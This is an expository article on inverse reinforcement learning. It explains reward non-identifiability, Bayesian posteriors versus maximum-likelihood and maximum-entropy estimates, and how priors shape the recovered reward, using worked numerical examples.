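# Bayesian posteriors and point estimates in inverse reinforcement learning

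## Why demonstrations leave the reward open, and what has to be decided

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem under its present name in 1998, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller.

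Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive when a goal is easier to show than to write down. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a remote-controlled helicopter that learned difficult manoeuvres from a skilled pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and programs that predict taxi drivers' routes. The person or system being observed is called the demonstrator (many papers write "expert"), and the records of its behaviour are called demonstrations.

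Demonstrations almost never single out one reward function. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes: demonstrations are limited in number, and several rewards would explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations. Anyone who wants to act on the demonstrations must therefore either choose one reward by some rule or keep a probability distribution over rewards and look for behaviour that does well across it.

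### Policies, returns and features

IRL papers usually describe the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives a probability to each action. The return of a policy π under R is the expected discounted sum of rewards that it earns:

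J(π; R) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy has the highest return available. The optimal Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The largest Q-value in a state is the value of that state, V(s). The Bellman equation ties these quantities to the reward, with s′ standing for the next state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

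Large problems have too many states to give each its own reward, so designers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a). A feature might indicate whether a car is on a toll road. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of the features under that policy. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so the return is the dot product of the weights and these totals, J(π; R) = w · μ(π).

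A trip with γ = 0.9 spends its first two steps on a toll road and arrives on the third. The discounted total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for the toll feature and 0.81 for the arrival feature. If each toll step costs 1 and arrival is worth 10, the return is −1.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. If each toll step costs 2, the return drops to 4.3. Averaging the two rewards makes each toll step cost 1.5 and gives a return of 5.25, halfway between the two returns.

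For a fixed policy, return is linear in the reward, and this does not require specially chosen features. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get the same result for any reward function by treating every possible transition as a separate feature. But the return of the best policy is the maximum of many linear functions, one per policy, and its slope changes wherever a change in the reward makes a different policy best. Optimal Q-values behave the same way.

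### From behaviour back to reward

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities, and has a record D of state-action pairs, but doesn't know the reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a four-state example to show that several different rewards may explain the same record. Their demonstrator takes the same action in every state. In state s1 that action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each; every other move is deterministic. The policy keeps returning to s1, so a high reward there would explain it, but so would a high reward at s2 or at s3. Ramachandran and Amir concluded that the proper answer to an IRL problem is a probability distribution over rewards.

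Getting from the record to a distribution takes an assumption about how actions depend on the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. People make mistakes, though, and Ramachandran and Amir assumed only that better actions are more likely:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over all actions b

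This is the softmax likelihood, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality. The rationality parameter, beta (β), sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. Suppose a state offers two actions with Q-values of 5 and 4. The demonstrator takes the better one 52% of the time when beta is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99% when it is 5. The model also assumes that people choose the worse action less often when the gap in Q-value is larger, which is a strong assumption and not always true.

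Ramachandran and Amir add that the demonstrator is really pursuing the reward (not exploring, for instance) and that the policy stays the same over time. The probability of the whole record is then the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Bayes' rule combines it with a prior p(R), the probability given to each reward before any demonstration comes in:

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D)

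The left-hand side is the posterior. The full likelihood of the demonstrations would also include the probability of each transition, but Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that fixed transition probabilities contribute the same factor for every reward, and so cancel. The chance outcome of an action is therefore no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. The paper also lists other models of the demonstrator that could replace the softmax in Bayes' rule, including one in which a whole trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return, and one in which the demonstrator is rational apart from occasional lapses.

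### What behaviour cannot reveal

Suppose the observer has watched long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. Under the softmax likelihood, the ratio of two such probabilities gives a difference in Q-values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/β) log[ P(a | s) / P(b | s) ]

Differences between actions in the same state are all that the observer gets. The overall level of the Q-values in each state is missing. Choose any number V(s) for each state, write L(s, a) for the amount by which action a falls short of the best action there, and the Bellman equation yields a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour:

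R(s, a) = V(s) − L(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Cao and colleagues show that perfect knowledge of the policy still leaves one free number per state in the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. In a problem with ten states and four actions, knowing the policy therefore removes 30 of the 40 unknowns. Their theorem concerns a demonstrator closely related to the softmax one, who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the two kinds of demonstrator leave exactly the same ambiguity.

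The simplest way to change a reward without changing behaviour is to add a constant c at every step. This raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the differences in return between policies stay the same. (This assumes a process that never ends. In a task that can finish, a bonus per step gives the agent a reason to take longer.) A reward that has the same value everywhere, such as zero, makes every action optimal, so it fits any demonstrator assumed to be optimal. Under the softmax likelihood, however, a constant reward implies that the demonstrator chooses at random, so consistent choices are evidence against it.

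Adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence the starting state. Every Q-value in state s falls by the same Φ(s), so the softmax probabilities do not change. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping never alters the optimal policy. Apart from positive rescaling, they found no other change that preserves the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

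In lecture slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) compares shaping with a naive bonus. A bicycle gets a reward of −1 for each step along a road and 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 for each step forwards. A step forwards and a step back now total 2 − 1 = 1 instead of −2, so the best plan is to repeat this round trip forever. Randløv and Alstrøm saw such looping in 1998, when their learning agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point. Shaping with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road also adds 3 to a step forwards, but it subtracts 3 from a step back. The round trip totals −2 again, which removes the incentive to repeat it. An observer who saw only the resulting behaviour could not tell whether the potentials were there.

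If the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, demonstrations leave it ambiguous in one more way. Raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another doesn't change the demonstrator's behavior, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for a softmax demonstrator with known beta, this and potential shaping account for all the ambiguity in the reward.

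If beta is known, a softmax demonstrator's rate of mistakes reveals the scale of the reward, because doubling the reward doubles every difference between Q-values and makes mistakes rarer. If beta is unknown, the scale can't be recovered this way. Only the product of beta and the Q-values enters the likelihood, so doubling the reward while halving beta changes nothing. For the same reason, a wrong guess at beta only rescales the learned reward in this idealised setting, as Skalse and Abate prove. The scale also can't be recovered from a demonstrator who never errs. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a policy identifies the best action but gives no information about how much worse the others are. An imperfect demonstrator is therefore more informative, provided that the mistakes really follow the softmax.

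This ambiguity matters little when choosing a policy in the same environment. All the rewards compatible with a fully known softmax policy rank every policy in the same order. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour determines which policies are best but, outside the most trivial environments, not how the rest are ranked. The ambiguity matters more when the learned reward is used in a different environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ at all from those in which the demonstrator acted, the learned reward and the true one are not guaranteed to favour the same policy. More varied demonstrations can reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*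 (2026), which extends the theory to continuous states and actions, finds that rewards in places the demonstrator never visits can also vary without affecting the observed behaviour.

The feasible set is the set of all rewards consistent with the demonstrator's policy under a stated model of behaviour. Some researchers choose one reward from this set by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that its feasible set still includes constant rewards, and selects the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' return and that of a policy known to be bad. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose one representative from all the shaped versions of a reward. Both rules are sensible, but neither adds evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. The Bayesian approach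 instead uses a prior to weight the rewards in the set. When two rewards make the demonstrations equally probable, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, and more demonstrations would not change it.

### Estimating the reward and choosing a policy

A posterior is not yet a decision. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two things that one might want from it.

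The goal of reward learning is to estimate the reward function itself. This is useful for a biologist modelling an animal, or for a poker program that estimates how its opponent values money or particular hands. The natural loss is the distance between the true reward R and the estimate R̂, for example the sum of absolute or squared errors across states.

Apprenticeship learning aims to learn a policy, so the loss is the policy loss, or regret, which is the return of the best policy under the true reward minus the return of the chosen policy under that same reward. Ramachandran and Amir compute this difference from every starting state and combine the results into one number. This loss does not measure how close the estimated reward is to the true one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs close to the demonstrator's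 under the demonstrator's own reward, though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

The two losses can rank the same estimates in opposite orders. Suppose the true reward is 1 for leaving by the north door and 0 for leaving by the south door. An estimate of 100 for north and 50 for south is off by 99 and 50, but an agent that follows it still goes north and loses no reward. An estimate of 0.4 for north and 0.6 for south is off by only 0.6 at each door, but an agent that follows it goes south and gets 0 instead of 1. Arora and Doshi reject direct comparison of rewards for this reason, and recommend comparing the values of the resulting policies under the true reward.

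Potential shaping also affects the two losses differently. It shifts the return of the best policy and that of the chosen policy by the same amount, so it leaves the policy loss unchanged, but it can change the distance between two reward functions. Anyone who reports an error in the estimated reward has therefore chosen, perhaps unknowingly, which of many behaviourally identical rewards to treat as the true one.

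### Four routes under three rewards

Suppose a delivery robot has watched a human driver and must choose among four routes, A to D. Only three reward functions are possible. R1 might put most weight on speed, R2 on a smooth ride, and R3 on keeping away from a school. Their prior probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The driver's recorded choices have probability 0.05 under R1, 0.09 under R2 and 0.06 under R3.

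Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood:

R1: 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030

R2: 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018

R3: 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012

The products add up to 0.060, which is p(D), the overall probability of the demonstrations. Dividing each product by p(D) gives posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The body of the table shows each route's return under each reward.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
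| Route A | 10 | 2 | −20 |
| Route B | 3 | 9 | −10 |
| Route C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Route D | 8 | 7 | −4 |

The three rewards rank the routes differently, so they cannot be shaped or rescaled versions of one another. All three remain possible because there is too little evidence. Enough demonstrations from a softmax driver would in principle tell them apart, but the robot has to choose before it has that many.

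Comparing returns within a column gives the policy loss. If R1 is the true reward, route A is best, and taking D instead gives a loss of 10 − 8 = 2. If R3 is true, C is best, and taking A gives a loss of 22. Comparing returns along a row takes more care, because they come from different rewards and behaviour does not determine the level of each reward. Adding 25 to every return in the R3 column leaves the likelihoods and policy losses unchanged, but it changes the −20 that makes route A look dangerous to 5. The example assumes that the prior has fixed a common zero and scale for all three rewards. Even under this assumption, and with agreement on every number in the table, reasonable criteria select different routes for the robot.

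## The maximum-likelihood reward

The simplest criterion leaves out the prior and selects the reward that maximises p(D | R), the probability of the demonstrations under R. In the four-route example that reward is R2, so the delivery robot would take route B, the best route under R2. But R2 has a posterior probability of only 0.3. Route B is worse than the best route by 7 if R1 is the true reward, and by 12 if R3 is. The driver's choices are only one and a half times as probable under R2 as under R3, but the robot would take the same route if they were a million times as probable.

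Programs usually maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, because this turns a product over many choices into a sum. The loss is then minus the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) splits the expected loss into two parts. One is the demonstrator's randomness, which no choice of reward can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the predicted ones, which is zero only when the two agree. Maximum likelihood therefore selects a reward by how well it predicts behaviour, without measuring its distance to the true reward or the policy loss.

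### Fitting one choice at a time

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, gave maximum-likelihood IRL its name and a short algorithm. It starts from random feature weights, computes the Q-values and action probabilities that follow from them, moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the log-likelihood fastest, and repeats. For a single choice of action a in state s, that direction is

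∇ log P(a | s) = β [ ∇Q(s, a) − Σ P(b | s) ∇Q(s, b) ], summing over all actions b

Here ∇Q(s, a) contains the rate at which Q(s, a) changes with each weight. If the agent acts optimally after a, these rates are the discounted feature totals that follow from taking a. Suppose one route has a discounted toll total of 1.9, another has none, and the current weights give each route a probability of 50%. If the demonstrator takes the free route, the gradient for the toll weight is β(0 − 0.95), so the algorithm lowers that weight.

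Optimal Q-values have kinks where the best action changes. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues smoothed them by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average that gives better actions more weight. They then gave the algorithm one path across a 5 × 5 grid with puddles. The path was one of many shortest routes to the goal and happened to miss the puddles. The algorithm gave the goal the highest reward and puddles a lower reward than dry ground, which made the observed path more probable (0.1662) than it would have been if puddles and dry ground had equal rewards. The lower reward for puddles may be right, but one dry path is weak evidence for it, and maximizing likelihood alone does nothing to moderate the inference.

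Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven algorithms in a larger test, on a 16 × 16 grid where 30% of moves did not go as intended. With 30 or more demonstrations, their own algorithm earned the most reward. Algorithms that gave the demonstrations higher probability generally earned more reward too.

### Maximum entropy as maximum likelihood

One of the six competitors was the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path ζ, and f̄ their average over the demonstrated paths. Many probability distributions over paths give expected feature totals equal to f̄. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out distribution that meets this constraint, so that it adds no preferences beyond those the features imply.

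The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier wᵢ to each feature constraint and maximise

H(P) + w · (E[f] − f̄)

over distributions P, where H is the entropy. The solution is an exponential,

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) sums the numerator over all paths. Putting this back into the expression gives log Z(w) − w · f̄. The last step is to minimise that over the multipliers. But the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is w · f̄ − log Z(w), the same quantity with its sign reversed. Minimising one maximises the other, so the multipliers are the maximum-likelihood reward weights for a demonstrator who picks whole paths with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward.

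The gradient of this likelihood is f̄ − E[f], the demonstrated feature totals minus the predicted ones. The two are equal at the maximum. Since return is linear in the features, the learner then gets the same return as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are.

The path model of Ziebart and colleagues differs from the softmax over optimal Q-values. In their example, three equally good paths lead from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch, and path 3 separates at the start. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. Under the softmax model, the two actions at the first junction are equally good, so path 3 gets one half and the others get a quarter each. Fitting the two models to the same trips would therefore give different rewards. On about 13,000 taxi trips around Pittsburgh, the path model matched at least 90% of the driver's route in 53.0% of test trips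 and the softmax model in 50.4%. In the grid experiment of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, the softmax model did better. They suspected that their demonstrations were too short for the path model, but the random moves may also have hurt its performance.

Both *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warn that the exponential formula holds only in deterministic environments. For other environments, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies the formula by the transition probabilities. This weights an action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that may follow. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 2 and a gamble gives 0 or 4 with equal chance. The safe action gets weight e² ≈ 7.4 and the gamble gets (1 + e⁴)/2 ≈ 27.8, so the model predicts the gamble 79% of the time, although both have an average reward of 2.

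Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy, repairs this by letting actions depend only on what has already happened. Its demonstrator is the one in the theorem of Cao and colleagues, who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The action probabilities are again a softmax, but the value of the next state is now

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), summing over all actions a

instead of the largest Q-value. This "soft" value is higher where there are more good options. In the three-path example it raises the value of the shared stretch just enough to restore one third for each path.

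### What the convergence guarantees cover

Early algorithms had to solve a complete planning problem after every change to the reward. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* by alternating one step of policy improvement with one step on the reward. They prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K steps. For a neural-network reward, this guarantees only a point where the likelihood stops rising, which may not be its maximum. For linear rewards, they prove that any such point is a global maximum.

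That last result concerns the likelihood averaged over every trajectory the demonstrator might produce. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a finite number of trajectories. In a deterministic environment, maximum likelihood and maximum causal entropy still give the same answer. In a random one, the log-likelihood contains an extra term for luck, the amount by which the states actually reached were better or worse than expected. Luck averages out over infinitely many trajectories but not over a finite number, and the extra term can destroy the convexity that makes the problem easy to solve. Maximum causal entropy remains convex. For linear rewards, the squared error of its weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, provided the weights are bounded and no two weight vectors produce the same behaviour.

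A learner with only a fixed data set must also estimate the transition probabilities. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) first fit a model of the environment, then maximise the likelihood with a penalty on actions whose outcomes the model predicts poorly. They show that the data need to cover only the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. With enough of these data and a linear reward, the learned reward's log-likelihood is within a chosen tolerance of the maximum. If the demonstrator behaves as the likelihood assumes, this bounds the KL divergence between the learned policy and the demonstrator's, but not the distance between the learned reward and the true one. On a running task with a simulated robot, the method scored 11,231 and the demonstrator 12,175. On one hopping data set, it scored 2,453, while simply copying the demonstrator's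 actions scored 2,801.

All this assumes that the model of the demonstrator is roughly right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* constructs a small data set from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a beta fixed in advance from their stated level of imperfection. Every reward that maximises the likelihood then rates the truly optimal behaviour as worse than some alternative by a constant amount. With a positive beta, the model can fit a frequent choice only by assigning it a higher value, so mistakes that are common enough look like preferences.

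### Flat directions

Rewards that produce the same action probabilities give the demonstrations the same likelihood. The likelihood therefore has a ridge instead of a single peak, and the data don't determine where on the ridge the estimate ends up.

The smallest case has one state, two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂, and beta equal to 1. The demonstrator takes the first action 73 times out of 100. The likelihood depends only on r₁ − r₂, and it is highest when the difference is log(73/27), or about 1. If p is the predicted probability of the first action, the gradient is 73 − 100p for r₁ and the negative of that for r₂, so gradient ascent never changes the sum of the rewards. It converges to (0.5, −0.5) from (0, 0) and to (5.5, 4.5) from (10, 0). An optimiser that adjusts one reward at a time would go from (0, 0) to (1, 0). All three results fit the data equally well, and more demonstrations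 would not distinguish between them.

In longer problems, potential shaping creates the same kind of ridge, with one flat direction per state if the reward can take any value. For rewards linear in features, *Fast Rates* proves that the flat directions are the same at every weight vector, so the algorithm cannot reach a point where the data would distinguish between rewards along them. Using few features can remove the flat directions, but then the choice of features, rather than the data, determines which of these rewards is selected.

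Econometricians met this problem earlier, because they study the same model under the name dynamic discrete choice. Their agent always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that with a suitable distribution of shocks, the agent's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the entropy-seeking demonstrator. Econometricians solve the problem by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose price was known. How often the demonstrator takes the anchor then determines the value of each state, and the remaining rewards follow from the Bellman equation. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) uses an anchor to estimate rewards without a model of the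 transitions, with an error that falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. If the assumed anchor rewards are wrong, the method returns a shaped version of the true reward, and the mistake cannot be detected from the data.

Besides these ridges, the likelihood has lower peaks when the demonstrations come from people with different aims. Taxi drivers, for example, may minimise time for one passenger and cost for another. The usual algorithm alternates between sorting trips into groups and fitting a reward to each group. *LiMIIRL* (2021) found that this algorithm often stops at solutions with a good likelihood but poor rewards, so the starting point matters here too.

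### Rewards that grow without limit

Sometimes there is no maximum at all. Suppose some reward makes every demonstrated action strictly the best in its state. Multiply that reward by c. All optimal Q-values are multiplied by c as well, and the probability of a demonstrated action a becomes

P(a | s) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−cβ [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)])), summing over the other actions b

Every difference in the brackets is positive, so as c grows, every term in the sum shrinks and the likelihood rises towards 1 without ever reaching it.

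If beta is 1 and a demonstrator makes the same choice 20 times out of 20, the probability of that record is 0.2% when the chosen action's Q-value is 1 higher than the other's, 87% when it is 5 higher, and 99.9% when it is 10 higher. The likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so it has no maximum. Logistic regression has the same problem when a line separates the two classes perfectly, because a steeper curve always fits better.

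Such records are not rare. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, a record qualifies whenever the demonstrator never takes two different actions in the same state. For example, the reward can be 0 for each demonstrated action and for one action in each unvisited state, and −1 for every other action. Every state then has value 0, and each demonstrated action is worth 1 more than any alternative. The path model also diverges if some weights make the demonstrated path better than all others.

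An optimizer climbing this slope stops when its allotted steps run out, so the size of the learned reward depends on how many steps it took. Theorists avoid the problem by assuming a limit. *Fast Rates* bounds the weights, and Zeng and colleagues bound the reward in their offline analysis. If the data are separable, the estimate then sits at the limit, so the choice of limit determines the reward's scale. A penalty on large weights, which amounts to a prior, also produces a finite maximum.

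The scale of a reward does not by itself affect planning, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Scale matters for prediction, because an inflated reward implies that the demonstrator will almost never make a mistake. It also matters if a designer adds another term to the reward, such as a fixed penalty for battery use, because an inflated reward would make that term negligible.

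### When the dynamics change

Maximum likelihood fits differences between Q-values, and a Q-value combines the immediate reward with the expected reward from later steps. If the estimate divides the two incorrectly, the resulting policy doesn't change as long as the transitions stay the same.

Suppose a robot is in a hallway where the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the office, and the discount factor is 0.9. One reward function gives 0.9 for going through the left door. Another gives nothing for going through either door but 1 for being in the kitchen one step later. Both make the left door better by 0.9, so they predict the same choices and have the same likelihood. They differ only by potential shaping, with a potential of 1 in the kitchen. If the rooms are swapped, the left door is still better by 0.9 under the first reward, but the right door is better by 0.9 under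 the second. A learner that had inferred the wrong reward would predict the demonstrator perfectly until the rooms were swapped.

Zeng and colleagues tested their 2022 algorithm in both situations. After one demonstration by a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,390 in the same environment, slightly more than the demonstrator's 5,351, while copying the demonstrator's actions directly scored 78. In the harder test, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot and used it to train a disabled version of that robot. Training on the learned reward produced a score of 188, compared with 320 for the true reward. Three rival methods scored between −1 and 156.

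The transferred reward depended only on the state, so it could not reward the choice of the left door itself. This restriction helps, but Kang shows that it identifies the reward up to a constant only if the environment's transitions are varied enough. If every action has the same effect, for instance, behaviour gives no information about which states the demonstrator likes.

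## The prior and how it changes the recovered reward

In the four-route example, the prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 made R1 the most probable reward, with a posterior of 0.5. Someone with no opinion about the driver might instead give each reward a prior probability of one third. The posterior probabilities are then proportional to the likelihoods of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.06, which gives 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. The most probable reward is now R2, and a robot that plans for it takes route B instead of route A. If R2 and R3 share the rest of the prior equally, R2 becomes the most probable reward when the prior for R1 drops below 9/19, or about 0.47.

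More evidence would settle this disagreement, because R1 and R2 predict different behaviour. R2 makes the driver's record 1.8 times as probable as R1 does, so another record like it would put R2 ahead even under the original prior. But when rewards predict the same behaviour, as many do, the choice of prior matters however long the observer watches.

### What common priors assume

Ramachandran and Amir mostly treat the rewards of different states as independent, so a density for one state's reward defines the whole prior. Their simplest density is uniform between −Rmax and Rmax. It gives every reward function in this box the same density, but the size of the box is an assumption. Suppose a demonstrator faces a one-step choice between two actions, with Rmax and beta both equal to 1. The rewards can differ by at most 2, so under the model the demonstrator takes the better action at most 88%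 of the time. If the demonstrator actually took it 99 times out of 100, the posterior would concentrate in a corner of the box.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest that people who would rather not choose Rmax give all rewards the same density, without bounds. This prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. The posterior is improper too, whatever the demonstrations, because adding a constant of any size to every state's reward leaves the softmax likelihood unchanged.

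A Gaussian prior has a density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), and a Laplace prior has one proportional to exp(−|r|/b). Ramachandran and Amir recommend both for problems where most states have negligible rewards. The two priors divide credit between states differently. Suppose we infer from a walker's choices that a detour is worth 2 in total, and the detour passes a fountain twice and a bookshop once. Among rewards that give this total, the Gaussian density is highest where the sum of squared rewards is smallest, with 0.8 for each pass of the fountain and 0.4 for the bookshop. The Laplace density is highest where the sum of absolute values is smallest, with 1 for each pass of the fountain and 0 for the bookshop.

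The width of the prior also affects the recovered reward. If a demonstrator makes the same choice 20 times out of 20, the likelihood alone has no maximum. With beta at 1 and an independent Gaussian prior on each of two actions' rewards, the most probable difference between the rewards is about 2.6 for a prior standard deviation of 1, and about 4.4 for a prior standard deviation of 3.

Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta prior for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. With x = r/Rmax, the prior's density is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), which is high at both ends of the range and low in the middle. The density is symmetric, so a high reward is as likely as a low one. A designer who expects few goals would need a version weighted toward low rewards.

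### Priors that link one state to another

Independence is often a poor assumption. In an adventure game, a state might record where the player stands, whether the player has a key and whether a door is locked. Once the player picks up the treasure chest, the door hardly matters, so two states that differ only in the lock should have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir express this with an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

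p(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. J sets how strongly neighbours affect each other, and H shifts the overall level. With this sign convention, J has to be negative for neighbours to agree.

To test it, they generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base. Estimates based on the Ising prior were significantly closer to the true rewards than those based on the uniform and Gaussian priors. The test measured the distance between the estimated and true rewards, not how well an agent would play using the estimates. Part of that distance comes from components that behaviour cannot reveal, so a prior can do well on this test by guessing them correctly. Such guesses are useful if they rest on real knowledge of dungeons, but that knowledge didn't come from the demonstrations.

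A Gaussian process prior links states through their features instead of their position. It makes the rewards of all states jointly Gaussian, with a correlation that depends on how similar two states are:

correlation(s, s′) = exp(−½ Σ λₖ (φₖ(s) − φₖ(s′))²)

If the only feature is the distance to the nearest red object and its λ is 1, the rewards of two states whose distances differ by 1 have a correlation of 0.61, and those of two states whose distances differ by 3 have a correlation of 0.01. A λ of zero makes a feature irrelevant. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, learns the λ values together with the rewards, so the data shape part of the prior. The method still needs a prior on the λ values, because without one the quantity it maximises can grow without limit as they shrink to zero.

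Levine and colleagues tested their Gaussian process method on 32 × 32 grids of coloured objects. The true reward was positive near objects of two particular colours, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, planning with the learned reward worked as well as planning with the true one, and the learned reward carried over well to new maps. Adding a Laplace prior to maximum entropy IRL improved its results, but its reward was a weighted sum of features, which could not express the combination of colours. The Gaussian process had the advantage that the true reward was a function of the features it received. It also assumes that rewards change smoothly with those features, so Levine and colleagues modify the formula for rewards with sharp boundaries.

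### Priors over several demonstrators

When demonstrations come from different people, fitting one reward to all of them can produce an average that describes nobody, while fitting each person separately ignores what they have in common. A hierarchical prior is a compromise that assumes each person's reward is drawn from an unknown distribution shared by the group. If nine drivers avoid toll roads, the model predicts that a tenth driver will avoid them too, until that driver's own trips indicate otherwise.

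*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a hierarchical model with a Dirichlet prior, under which rewards are never negative and sum to one across states. This fixes the scale of the reward, so doubling the reward can no longer cancel out halving beta. However, the prior can represent a penalty only as a lack of reward. In randomly generated environments with 20 tasks, the hierarchical model had a lower policy loss than a model without the shared layer, and its advantage grew with more demonstrations. A model that assumed a single common reward slowly got worse. The test conditions favoured the hierarchical model, because the tasks came from the same kind of hierarchy that it assumes.

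Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also find the softmax assumption hard to justify, and propose a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is. Their method samples policies that fit the demonstrations, computes each policy's loss under each candidate reward, and gives more weight to rewards under which the loss is plausibly small. This removes beta, but the candidate rewards still need initial weights.

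A nonparametric prior doesn't fix the number of kinds of demonstrator in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) builds on a method by Choi and Kim that uses a Dirichlet process. The program repeatedly reassigns each demonstration to a group with its own reward. The chance of joining an existing group is proportional to the group's size times the probability of the demonstration under that group's reward. The chance of starting a new group is proportional to a constant α times the demonstration's probability under a newly drawn reward. With 20 demonstrations and α = 5, the chance of a new group is 5/(19 + 5), or about 21%, before considering how well each reward explains the demonstration.

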